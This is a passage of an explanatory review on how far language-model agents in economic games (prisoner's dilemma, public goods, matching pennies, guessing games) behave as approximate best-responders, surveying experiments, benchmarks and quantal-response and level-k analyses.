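# Language-model agents in game theory: how far they can be modelled as approximate best-responders

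## What does it mean to model a language model as a best-responder?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one party's choice depends on what others choose. Economists use it to analyse prices, auctions and bargaining. In recent years researchers have also applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A typical experiment describes a game to a model in words, records the model's move, and compares it with the move that would earn the most given what the other players do. A player who always makes that move is a best-responder. If language models came close to being best-responders, researchers could use existing theory to predict much of what happens when models bid, negotiate or set prices against one another. There are reasons to doubt that they do, since models also split things evenly, follow rules and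 keep promises in games where doing so earns them fewer points.

### The agent and its game

A language model on its own turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when surrounding code lets it act and shows it the results. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the harness. Most game experiments use very little of it. The models have typically had only a script as their prompt, with no tools or added reasoning machinery.

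*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) prints such a script in full. According to the script, the model is taking part in a decision-making study, in which it and another participant will choose at the same time and will not interact again. The next four lines give both sides' dollar earnings for each combination of choices. The options have neutral letters such as J and F, and the model answers with one of them, either at once or after written reasoning. Nobody pays out the earnings, and the prompt contains no instruction to maximize them. In games with several rounds, the prompt also includes a record of earlier moves. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) include the last three rounds in *CoopEval*, a benchmark of cooperation between models.

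A game consists of a set of players, a list of actions for each, and a payoff function $u_i(a_i, a_{-i})$ for each player $i$, where $a_i$ is the player's own action and $a_{-i}$ is everyone else's. The payoff is a number that the experimenter assigns to an outcome. A strategy is a rule for choosing actions. In a game played once, it may be a single action or a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. The value of a mixed strategy is the average of the payoffs, weighted by those probabilities. In a game with many rounds, the rule has to cover every possible situation, so Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, defines a strategy as a function from the history of play to a probability distribution over actions. This definition suits a language model fairly well, because the history is in the prompt and repeated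 sampling from the model yields a distribution over answers.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In a game that recurs throughout this literature, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The payoffs are as follows, with the row player's listed first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 3 and cooperating earns 2. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting earns one point more either way, so a player who wants points doesn't need to guess what the other will do. Cooperation is therefore strictly dominated, meaning that another action gives the player a higher payoff whatever the others choose. The same is true for the other player, so two players who each maximise their own payoff get 1 each, when they could have got 2 each by cooperating.

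Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves nobody worse off and at least one player better off. It also raises welfare, which usually means the sum of the payoffs. The sum is 2 when neither player cooperates, 3 when one does and 4 when both do because, as Tewolde and colleagues point out, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Summing payoffs assumes that a point is worth as much to one player as to another. Till Grüne-Yanoff stresses in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* that the utilities of standard game theory cannot be compared between people in this way. Identifying a Pareto improvement does not require such comparisons. By either measure, the prisoner's dilemma is a social dilemma. It is also a cooperation problem as *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues,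 2020) describes one, because the players could raise their joint welfare but cannot easily do so.

### Best responses, exact and approximate

In many games no action is dominated, so a player's best move depends on what the other players do. In the stag hunt, two hunters who hunt a stag together get 2 each, a hunter who hunts a hare gets 1 for certain, and a hunter who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. Hunting the stag is a best response only if the probability that the partner also hunts it is at least one half.

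A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff against given strategies of the others. An approximate best response may fall short by a small amount, written $\varepsilon$. With $s_i$ for the player's strategy and $s_{-i}$ for everyone else's, the condition is

$$u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) \;\ge\; \max_{s_i'} u_i(s_i', s_{-i}) - \varepsilon .$$

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates with probability $p$ gives up $p$ points on average, whatever the other player does, so it meets the condition exactly when $p \le \varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an agent that cooperates in one game out of ten meets it, but one that always cooperates gives up ten times the allowed amount. At $\varepsilon = 1$, every strategy meets it, so the condition excludes nothing. Anyone who calls a model an approximate best-responder therefore has to state $\varepsilon$ and the scale of the payoffs.

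Whether an agent is best-responding also depends on whether we judge its choice against the others' actual play or its forecast of their play. Kang applies the same inequality to the agent's forecast, over the whole future of a repeated game with later payoffs discounted. Under this definition, a hunter who goes for the hare after wrongly expecting a partner to stay at home is still best-responding.

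A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others. If each is only an approximate best response, the set is an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. The stag hunt has one equilibrium in which both players hunt stag and another in which both hunt hare. Some games have equilibria only in mixed strategies, where players choose at random. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. A player whose choice is predictable loses, so in equilibrium each player chooses heads half the time. Equilibrium requires each player to best respond and to have correct expectations about the others' strategies.

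### More players and more rounds

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each player can put an endowment into a common pool, the experimenter multiplies the pool by a factor larger than 1 and smaller than the number of players, and everyone receives an equal share, whether or not they contributed. Tewolde and colleagues use three players and a factor of 1.5, so a contributed unit returns only half a unit to the player who gave it, and contributing is again a dominated action. Each player earns 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if none does. A lone free-rider earns 2, while the two contributors get 1 each.

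Repeating the prisoner's dilemma changes the analysis only if the players do not know when it will stop. If they know there will be ten rounds, defection is best in the tenth, just as in a single game, because there is no future to protect. Since nothing done in the ninth round can then change what happens in the tenth, defection is best in the ninth too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument, called backward induction, implies constant defection for any known number of rounds. The economist Reinhard Selten worked through the same argument for a chain store facing a series of local competitors. He accepted its logic but wrote that he would not follow it in the store's place, and he had not yet met anyone who said they would.

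Now suppose another round follows each round with probability $\delta$. Both players might cooperate until someone defects and then defect for good, a strategy called grim trigger. Continuing to cooperate then yields $2/(1-\delta)$ in expectation. Defecting now yields 3 once and 1 per round afterwards, or $3 + \delta/(1-\delta)$ in expectation. Cooperation is at least as good whenever $\delta \ge 1/2$. At the value of 0.8 that Tewolde and colleagues use, cooperating yields 10 points and defecting yields 7. Cooperation can therefore be a best response, so seeing it in an open-ended game is not evidence against the best-response model. Constant defection is also an equilibrium of this game. The folk theorem, a standard result, says that sufficiently patient players can sustain a very wide range of outcomes in equilibrium, so finding that agents reached an equilibrium in an open-ended game rules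 out little about how they played.

### Yardstick, description and target

Researchers put these concepts to three different uses, and evidence that bears on one may leave another untouched.

Researchers most often use the best-responder model as a benchmark for a language model's behaviour. In a Cournot market, for example, firms decide how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) set GPT-4 and two related models against a firm programmed to play its equilibrium strategy in every period, and recorded whether the models' decisions settled down and whether they settled at the Nash level. This measures how far the models are from equilibrium play without assuming that they maximise profit. The distance can look misleadingly small. In one version of Foster's game, equilibrium calls for each of two actions half the time, and the open-weight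 model Gemma 4 chose each exactly half the time when its answers were pooled. But the model had picked the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies, and Foster had listed each action first in half of the prompts.

Used as a description, the best-responder model means that agents do in fact choose actions that come close to maximising their expected payoff. The clearest case is Kang, who accepts that language models are not exact maximisers, because their answers are randomly sampled. Kang instead models an agent that draws one guess about its opponent's strategy from its current beliefs and best-responds to that guess, and proves that, under certain conditions on learning, such an agent's play eventually comes within any given $\varepsilon$ of a best response to its own forecast. Other researchers relax the description in other ways, using quantal response, in which actions with higher payoffs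 are more likely but never certain, or level-k reasoning, in which the player thinks only a few steps ahead about what the others will do.

Equilibrium can also be a target that developers ought to train or prompt agents towards. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), a model receives the payoff table of a two-player zero-sum game and proposes a mixed strategy for each side. Its reward is 1 minus the pair's exploitability, which measures how much the players could gain by switching to better replies and is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. This trains the model to solve games for both sides at once, which is a somewhat different skill from playing one side against a live opponent. Prompting is an easier way to pursue the same end. Tewolde and colleagues, for example, tell every model to maximise its own points. Findings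 about how models behave today may show how far they are from equilibrium, but they cannot refute the claim that developers ought to aim for it.

Ordinary game theory has long had a similar split between advising people and predicting them. In work on language models the uses are easily confused, sometimes within one paper. Kang calls Nash equilibrium a "natural benchmark", proves that a class of agents approaches it, and counts not approaching it as a failure. The experiments in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) show why the distinction matters, since a model that can work out a best response when asked may not choose one by default. Most models could follow an explicit instruction to play the best response to a stated utility function. But when the prompt asked them to maximise their own utility over several rounds, and made clear that the game was not zero-sum,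 they tended to raise the players' total utility rather than move towards equilibrium.

### What a departure from equilibrium can mean

A language model can depart from the predicted play and still be best-responding, because the prediction also rests on assumptions about what the players want and know. Weibull's (2000) *Testing game theory* makes this argument about human subjects, and it carries over to language models. In a small bargaining game, a proposer can offer an even split of a sum of money or a 90/10 split in the proposer's own favour. The responder can accept the uneven split or reject it, which leaves both with nothing. If both care only about their own money, the responder takes the 10 percent and the proposer, foreseeing this, asks for 90. In related experiments, many people offer a sizable share, and many reject small ones. Weibull counts five assumptions behind the prediction: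 the responder prefers a little money to none, the responder acts on this preference, the proposer knows both of these things, the proposer prefers 90 percent to 50, and the proposer acts on that preference. The results contradict the five assumptions taken together but don't show which is false. A responder who would rather see both get nothing than accept 10 percent is best-responding by rejecting it, and a proposer who knows this does well to offer half.

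Weibull therefore distinguishes a game protocol, which consists of the rules and material rewards, from a game, which also includes the players' preferences. A prompt gives a language model a protocol. The model may put weight on the other player's payoff, follow a norm, or have no stable goal, and we cannot tell which from the payoff table.

An agent that pursues exactly the listed payoffs can also depart from equilibrium if its expectations about the opponent are mistaken, or merely different from those that equilibrium assumes. Foster used a lopsided version of matching pennies in which one prize for the row player is eight times the base amount. In equilibrium, the row player still chooses each action half the time, because its mix only has to leave the opponent indifferent between actions. All six models that reasoned before answering chose the action with the big prize in at least 95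 percent of replies. But that action pays more on average whenever the opponent makes the move that allows the big prize more than one time in eight, and GPT-6 Luna, as the opponent, made that move 23 percent of the time. Against such an opponent, with a base prize of $10, the big-prize action earns about $26 on average and the other action about $18. The row player's choice is therefore close to a best response, even though it counts as a large failure when measured by distance from equilibrium.

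This could make the description impossible to refute, since any choice maximises some objective. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the same complaint about game theory in general, that the theory predicts nothing if the analyst may rewrite the payoffs after every unexpected choice. The analyst can avoid the problem by committing to an objective in advance, then changing the game's payoffs, the opponent or the number of rounds and checking whether the same objective predicts the new choices.

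The wording of the prompt also matters here. A model that gives up money does not violate Foster's instructions. Tewolde and colleagues, however, tell the model that its own points are the goal. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, an agent can expect to earn more points by cooperating only if it believes the other player's choice will vary with its own, as a copy's might. An agent that cooperates without that belief has either miscalculated or is pursuing something other than its points.

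## How did earlier studies come to measure language models against Nash play?

The first researchers to put language models into economic games mostly wanted to know whether models could stand in for human subjects, since models are cheaper to recruit. The economist John Horton gave a GPT-3 model the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split money with another who has no say. Phelps and Russell (2025), whose work first circulated in 2023, tested GPT-3.5 in the same game and in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Human behaviour is the natural standard for this purpose. Researchers adopted payoff-maximising play as the standard as they began to ask how well the models played.

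### Desires, beliefs and actions

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?*, split rationality into three abilities. A rational player has clear desires, forms beliefs about what others will do, and takes the action that best serves the desires given the beliefs. In slightly simplified notation, the player chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim p(\omega \mid I)}\,[D(a,\omega)],$$

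where $I$ is the information the player has, $\omega$ is the opponent's move, and $D$ measures how much the player wants the outcome. $D$ need not be the player's own payoff, so an altruist can be perfectly rational by this definition. Fan and colleagues tested each ability with a different game, using GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

They used the dictator game to test whether the models could act on a desire they were given. The prompt gave the model a preference for equality, for the highest joint income, for its own income or for the other player's income. The model then chose between two splits, only one of which suited the preference. All three models chose correctly every time when the preference was for equality or their own income. GPT-3 did badly with the other two preferences, choosing correctly in three to five trials out of ten for joint income and in one trial out of thirty for the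 other player's income. GPT-3.5 chose correctly in 60 to 100 percent of the trials where it was supposed to favour the other player, depending on the alternative split. GPT-4 made one mistake in the whole game.

Fan and colleagues tested models' beliefs with ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a simple pattern. The opponent might repeat one move, cycle through two or three, copy or counter the model's last move, or choose at random with a 70 percent preference for one move. A win earned 2 points, a tie 1 and a loss 0. GPT-4 beat the constant opponent reliably after about three rounds and improved against the cycles as the game went on. None of the models did noticeably better than chance against the opponent with a favourite move. Always countering that move would have earned 1.55 points a round on average, while choosing uniformly at random earns 1. Choosing uniformly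 at random is also the Nash equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, so a model that played the equilibrium perfectly would have failed this test, which measured the ability to exploit a particular opponent.

Fan and colleagues tested the models' choice of action with a two-player simplification of the ring-network game from experimental economics. The opponent has one action that gives it a higher payoff whatever the player does. The player can see this from the payoffs and should choose the best reply to that action. Fan and colleagues asked for the player's move in three ways, with four versions of the payoffs. The table gives the range of correct actions across the four versions.

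| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model chooses straight from the payoffs | 5–40% | 10–50% | 0–10% |
| Model first forecasts the opponent's move | 0–30% | 25–65% | 60–75% |
| Researchers supply the forecast | 10–75% | 80–95% | 100% |

When GPT-4 chose directly from the payoffs, it almost always picked the wrong action, though random choice would have been right half the time. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 predicted the opponent's move correctly in at least 95 percent of trials, but they often didn't act on the prediction. GPT-3.5 tended to ignore its forecast and take the action with the higher average payoff across the opponent's two moves, much as a player with limited reasoning depth would. GPT-4 more often changed a correct forecast to a wrong one.

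Fan and colleagues concluded that social scientists should be cautious about replacing human subjects with models. They also described large gaps between models and humans, although no people took part in their experiments. Their results are better evidence that a model can fail to best-respond for several reasons. In the ring-network game, the older models had the right preferences and expectations but still failed to choose the best response.

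### Ten rounds with the same partner

Akata, Schulz and colleagues studied repeated two-player games in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, posted as a preprint in May 2023 and published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. They started from behavioural game theory, which studies how people depart from selfish maximisation. Five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, played 1,224 ten-round games from six families of two-player, two-action games.

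Akata and colleagues compared the models by dividing each one's points by the most it could have won if both players had acted entirely in its favour. GPT-4 came first with 0.854. The score measures points won, and Nash players can do poorly on it. In the prisoner's dilemma that Akata and colleagues examined more closely, each player gets 8 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets nothing. Two players who always cooperate would therefore score 0.8 each, while two Nash players would score 0.5 each.

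In that game, GPT-4 defected in every remaining round after a single defection by its partner, even if the partner went back to cooperating. Akata and colleagues call the model "unforgiving and selfish" and point out that constant defection is the equilibrium strategy when both players know the number of rounds. But GPT-4 was less selfish than that description suggests. It cooperated in all ten rounds with a copy of itself and with a programmed partner that always cooperated, earning 80 points from the programmed partner when it could have earned 100 by defecting throughout. Cooperating until the partner defects, and defecting from then on, is the grim trigger strategy. It is not an equilibrium in a game of known length, because a player scores more by defecting in the last round. Akata and colleagues report that GPT-4 did not change its behaviour in the last round.

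The other models varied widely. Llama 2 and an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, cooperated in every round with every partner, including one that always defected, against which they earned nothing. Claude 2 defected in at least 80 percent of rounds against every partner. GPT-4's choices also depended on what the prompt included about its partner. When told that its partner would defect once and cooperate otherwise, GPT-4 defected in every round, which is the best response. When told that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it went back to cooperating after a defection.

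Models did worse in a game called Battle of the Sexes. Two players earn points only if they pick the same option. Each has a different favourite, which earns that player 10 points and the other 7. People often settle into taking turns. Against a programmed partner that took turns, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite. It earned 10 points in half of the rounds and nothing in the others, for an average of 5, while alternating would have averaged 8.5. GPT-4 still did not alternate when Akata and colleagues changed the order and labels of the options, the currency, the cover story and the payoffs.

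When they asked GPT-4 to predict the partner's next move, though, it got the alternation right from round 5 onwards, and from round 3 if it was watching the game as an outsider. So they had it predict the partner's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought, and it then took turns from round 5. Asking for the prediction first had also helped GPT-4 in the ring-network game.

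Akata and colleagues then recruited 195 people to play both games against GPT-4, with or without the prediction step. The step increased coordination and the human players' scores in Battle of the Sexes, and slightly increased mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. So prompting a model to follow the stages of a best response does not necessarily bring it closer to Nash play.

### Distance from equilibrium as a score

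Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Competing Large Language Models in Multi-Agent Gaming Environments*, went further and built a benchmark in which equilibrium play usually earns full marks. Ten copies of a model play one another in eight games, and a formula converts their choices into a score from 0 to 100. In the public goods game each of the ten players has 20 tokens and the multiplier is 2, so a contributed token returns only a fifth of a token to its owner. With $\bar c$ for the average contribution, the score is

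$$100 \times \frac{20 - \bar c}{20}.$$

The group scores 100 if nobody contributes, which leaves each player with 20 tokens, but 0 if everyone contributes everything, which leaves each player with 40.

In the diner's dilemma, ten diners split a bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive dish, although all would be better off if everyone ordered the cheap one. Qwen-2 scored 0 and GPT-4 Turbo 0.9 because they almost always ordered the cheap dish. Huang and colleagues describe such behaviour in GPT-3.5 both as spontaneous cooperation that raises social welfare and as low performance.

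There is some case for marking down cooperation. Players in the public goods game are instructed to maximise their own tokens, so contributing is a mistake. GPT-3.5 also contributed similar amounts when the multiplier was zero and every contributed token was lost, which is hard to explain as concern for the group. The prompt for the diner's dilemma is vaguer. The model is told to maximise its overall satisfaction while balancing the quality of the dish against the shared cost, which it could reasonably take as a reason to order the cheap dish. GPT-3.5 scored between 0 and 57 across five wordings of this prompt. Telling it to think step by step raised its score from 4 to 82.5 but left the diners worse off.

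A model can also score highly without responding well to the other players. In another of the games, players choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0, and the score falls as the average choice rises. If nine players choose 50, as GPT-3.5 tended to in the first round, and one chooses 0, the average is 45 and the target is 30. The player who chose 0 loses because 50 is closer to the target, even though choosing 0 improves the group's score.

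In two of the games, the score does not measure how close play is to equilibrium. In the sealed-bid auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid, the score is the average percentage by which bids fall short of the item's value to the bidder. Bidding nothing would score 100. If ten bidders know that values are spread evenly over a range, the textbook equilibrium is to bid nine-tenths of one's value, which would score 10. In Battle Royale, a shooting game with one survivor, the score is the share of turns in which players aim at the most accurate remaining opponent, even though Huang and colleagues note that missing on purpose is sometimes the better move.

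Gemini 1.5 Pro scored highest overall of the thirteen models, at 69.8. The overall score averages such different formulas that it is hard to interpret as closeness to Nash play. All thirteen models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Best response as a design goal

If a model plays badly on its own, a programmer can build the missing reasoning around it. *Game of Thoughts* (Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) first tested Llama 2 unaided, asking it for a move many times and treating the frequencies of its answers as a mixed strategy. In one game, Colonel Blotto, two commanders divide troops among battlefields, and whoever wins more fields wins. Of the 13 allocations the model favoured, 12 were easy to beat. The two most common each left two fields empty and could at best draw.

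Kempinski and colleagues then put the model inside an outer loop. A program draws a move from the current strategy, tells the model that its opponent will probably play that move, and asks for a reply, which serves as a candidate best response. Once it has a batch of replies, the program tests each one against a sample of moves from the current strategy and records which earns the most. It repeats this comparison many times and uses each reply's share of wins as its probability in the next strategy, which filters out the bad replies.

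The loop has three versions. The simplest responds only to the latest strategy. Another uses fictitious play, a method from the 1950s, and responds to an even mixture of all earlier strategies. The most elaborate uses policy-space response oracles. It keeps a list of moves, computes a Nash equilibrium for the game restricted to that list, asks the model for replies to this equilibrium, and adds the most common reply to the list.

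In the simplest loop, the model responded only to the latest strategy, and its play cycled. In Colonel Blotto, each new strategy beat the one before it but could lose to the one before that, and the cycle repeated every three rounds. Kempinski and colleagues measured an exploitability of 1 for this loop, 0.22 for fictitious play and 0.27 for the response-oracle version. In an auction where losers also pay their bids, exploitability was 0.63 for fictitious play and 0.059 for the response-oracle version. In the prisoner's dilemma, all three versions reached zero exploitability within two rounds, meaning they defected. The prompt had told the model to care only about itself.

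Kempinski and colleagues also prove that an idealised form of the response-oracle loop reaches a Nash equilibrium in any finite symmetric game, assuming the model has some chance of proposing each possible move. Every move is then eventually added to the list, and once that happens, an equilibrium for the list is an equilibrium for the whole game. A random number generator would also satisfy this assumption, so the theorem is not evidence that the model has strategic skill.

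Training can move a model towards equilibrium without an outer loop. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* does this most directly, by rewarding the model for closeness to equilibrium. Other developers reward success in games against copies of the same model. Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe two such systems from 2025. In SPIRAL, a model plays zero-sum language games against itself while reinforcement learning updates it. MARSHAL also includes cooperative games. According to Hao and colleagues, both systems improved the models' reasoning on other tasks too.

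Equilibrium is a sensible goal in a two-player zero-sum game. One player's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no joint benefit to lose, and an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player the best result it can secure whatever the opponent does. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can gain by cooperating, and equilibrium play gives up that gain.

### How the surveys divide the field

By 2025, several surveys had covered this work. In *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) sort it by whether researchers use game theory to test models, to improve and explain them, or to predict their effects on society. Their account of behaviour begins with models' failures to find the optimal action in small games. It includes the failures that Fan and colleagues found in the ring-network game, but omits that the models usually predicted the opponent's move correctly.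 Sun and colleagues have no section on norms and mostly leave cooperation between models and people to future research. They warn that tests designed for human reasoning may not suit systems that predict text.

*A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (Feng, Dou and colleagues, 2025) has three main parts, which cover the game, the agent and the method of evaluation. None of the three is devoted to norms, but the part on agents covers preferences and beliefs as well as reasoning, which allows for an agent with a goal other than maximising its own payoff.

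Hao and colleagues stay closest to textbook theory. They arrange the literature by players, strategies, payoffs and information, and assume that players are rational and maximise expected utility. That utility can include a shared team payoff. Norms come in under payoffs, as something a designer imposes. The designer can subtract a penalty from an agent's reward $R_i$,

$$\tilde R_i = R_i - \lambda_i \Psi_i ,$$

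where $\Psi_i$ measures how bad the behaviour is and $\lambda_i$ how heavily the designer punishes it. Or the designer can rule out any action for which $\Psi_i$ passes a threshold. With a large enough penalty, obeying the rule is a best response, and an agent that cannot break a rule has no choice to make about it. Neither device represents a norm that members of a group keep up through their own reactions to one another.

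### Why the framing caught on, and how far it goes

Huang and colleagues give three practical reasons for using game theory: it reduces many real situations to simple models, equilibrium provides something to measure, and researchers can change a game's parameters to create versions that a language model is unlikely to have seen in training. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, so in such games there is always an equilibrium to compare a language model's play with. Equilibria depend only on the payoffs, so they are the same for every language model.

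A human standard is harder to obtain than Nash equilibrium, which is available at once for a new game and has been the subject of decades of theorems. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) compared models with people and reproduced overall patterns of human cooperation, but for games that people had not yet played, it could only register predictions for later experiments to check. Equilibrium is less helpful when a game has several equilibria, as the stag hunt and Battle of the Sexes do, because the theory does not tell a player which one to expect.

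This is why Nash play became a common yardstick. Fan and colleagues, Akata and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues all judged models against some form of payoff-maximising play and reported that they often fell short. Only Huang and colleagues made distance from equilibrium the main measure, and in reviewing earlier work they noted a lack of studies comparing play over many rounds with mixed equilibria. Kempinski and colleagues, and developers who train models on games, treat best response as a target, which they have reason to pursue because models do not reach it unaided.

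Theoretical work more often describes models as best-responders. Kang's proofs depend on a version of this description, and so does the framework of Hao and colleagues. They cite MAC-SPGG (2025), whose designers prove that, with the right rewards, it is an equilibrium for every model to contribute to a public good. Predicting from this proof that models will contribute requires assuming that they respond to those rewards as payoff-maximisers would.

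The experimenters therefore mostly did not treat language models as approximate best-responders, though part of the theory does. They often made a weaker assumption, that a competent player would best-respond. Huang and colleagues write that people's ability to reach Nash equilibrium "reflects their capacity in decision-making", and by that standard a model that cooperates looks like a weak player. Fan and colleagues could avoid this because they checked what a model was trying to achieve separately from whether its action achieved it. The benchmark fixes the goal in the prompt and scores only the action, so a model that misunderstands the game can receive the same low score as one that gives weight to the other players' payoffs.

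## Can noise or limited reasoning depth save the best-response model?

People depart from Nash equilibrium too, and economists have long loosened the best-response model in two ways to fit them. One lets players make mistakes, but the more payoff a mistake loses them, the less often they make it. The other limits how many steps ahead players reason about each other. In both, players still pursue their own payoffs. If these models also fit language models, many of the failures seen on benchmarks would be small departures from best response.

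### Noisy best responses

In the quantal response model, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, a player chooses action $a$ with probability

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda u(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\lambda u(a')}} ,$$

where $u(a)$ is the action's expected payoff given the player's forecast of the others, and $\lambda \ge 0$ is the player's precision. This is the logit version, the most common one. At $\lambda = 0$ the player ignores payoffs and every action is equally likely. As $\lambda$ grows, the player approaches an exact best response. In a quantal response equilibrium, all players respond in this way to one another's noisy play.

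With $n$ actions, a quantal responder's expected payoff is within $(\ln n)/\lambda$ of the best available, so a responder with high precision $\lambda$ is also an approximate best-responder. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) uses a bound of this kind to show that a noisy decision-maker does nearly as well as an optimal one.

Noise can account for some departures from equilibrium. In Foster's lopsided matching pennies, all six models that reasoned before answering chose the big-prize action more often as the prize grew. Their estimated slopes were 0.33 to 0.36, where equilibrium predicts zero. The logit formula predicts a positive slope because an action is more likely to be chosen when its payoff rises.

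*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) gives reasons why it is harder to treat $\lambda$ as a trait of a language model. The fitted value depends on the payoff scale, so stating the same payoffs in cents instead of dollars divides it by 100. It also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next word. Temperature has its effect through a formula of the same logit form, so we cannot tell from choices alone whether a model is insensitive to payoffs or its user has set a high temperature.

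### Why noise cannot produce majority cooperation

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma introduced earlier, defecting always pays 1 point more than cooperating. If a player expects the other to cooperate with probability $q$, cooperating pays $2q$ on average and defecting pays $2q + 1$. The logit rule gives

$$P(\text{cooperate}) = \frac{e^{2\lambda q}}{e^{2\lambda q} + e^{\lambda(2q+1)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\lambda}} .$$

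The forecast $q$ cancels out, so for these payoffs the probability of cooperating depends only on $\lambda$. It is one half at $\lambda = 0$, 27 percent at $\lambda = 1$ and 5 percent at $\lambda = 3$, and it never exceeds one half. An agent that cooperates in most one-shot games is therefore not a noisy maximiser of the listed payoffs, whatever its precision.

The bound holds for any noise, not only logit noise, that leaves a better-paying action at least as likely as a worse-paying one. In a public goods game, where players lose money on each token they contribute, the same condition keeps the average contribution at or below half the endowment.

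Cooperation rates below one half are harder to interpret. A rate of 27 percent could come from noise or from a weak concern for the other player. Experimenters can test the noise explanation by changing how many points a player loses by cooperating. If $\lambda$ stays at 1 and the loss rises from 1 point to 2, the rate should fall from 27 to 12 percent.

Repeated games need a separate argument because a choice can affect later rounds. Against grim trigger in the open-ended game described earlier, cooperating earns 10 points and defecting 7, so a player with $\lambda = 1$ who compares these totals cooperates with 95 percent probability. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models play differently when the expected length of a repeated prisoner's dilemma changes. Even when both players know the number of rounds, cooperating early can raise a player's total if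 the partner is likely to cooperate in return. In the last round, a choice can no longer affect later play, so the bound applies again. In the ten-round games of Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 cooperated with a constant cooperator in every round, including the last, so its behaviour is hard to explain as noise.

### Limited depth

Level-k reasoning keeps the best response exact but limits the player's forecast of what the others will do. A level-0 player does not think about the others. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on.

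The standard example is the game of guessing two-thirds of the average, which Huang and colleagues also used. If level-0 players choose at random from 0 to 100, their average is 50. A level-1 player expects this and guesses two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone else to guess 33.3 and so guesses 22.2, and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. A level-$k$ player guesses $50 \times (2/3)^k$, which approaches the equilibrium of 0 as $k$ grows.

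In the cognitive hierarchy model, a player expects a mixture of all the lower levels. The levels follow a Poisson distribution with mean $\tau$, and a level-$k$ player gives each lower level $j$ the weight

$$f_k(j) = \frac{\tau^j / j!}{\sum_{m=0}^{k-1} \tau^m / m!} .$$

With $\tau = 1.5$, a level-2 player expects 40 percent of the others to be at level 0 and 60 percent at level 1. The expected average is $0.4 \times 50 + 0.6 \times 33.3 = 40$, so this player guesses 26.7. Researchers usually report $\tau$ as a model's average depth of reasoning.

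Limited reasoning depth cannot push cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma above one half either. Level-0 players who choose at random cooperate half the time. Players at every higher level defect, because defection is the best response whatever they expect the other player to do.

### What researchers found when they fitted these models

Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, estimated the reasoning depth of six models in three kinds of game and compared the models with people in earlier experiments. The games were the guessing game, a two-person version in which the players have different target multipliers and ranges of numbers, and the money request game. In the money request game, each player asks for 11 to 20 units of money and receives that amount, plus a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the other player. Kader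 and Lee treated asking for 20 as level 0, so asking for 19 is level 1 and asking for 18 is level 2. The table gives their estimates of $\tau$.

| | Guessing, 2/3 of average | Guessing, 4/3 of average | Two-person guessing | Money request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.00 | not run | 0.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.00 | not run | 0.00 |
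| o1-preview | 4.42 | 0.95 | 2.84 | 1.21 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, thinking | 4.00 | 0.00 | 1.94 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.46 | 0.00 | 1.51 | 1.00 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.36 | 1.78 | 3.14 |

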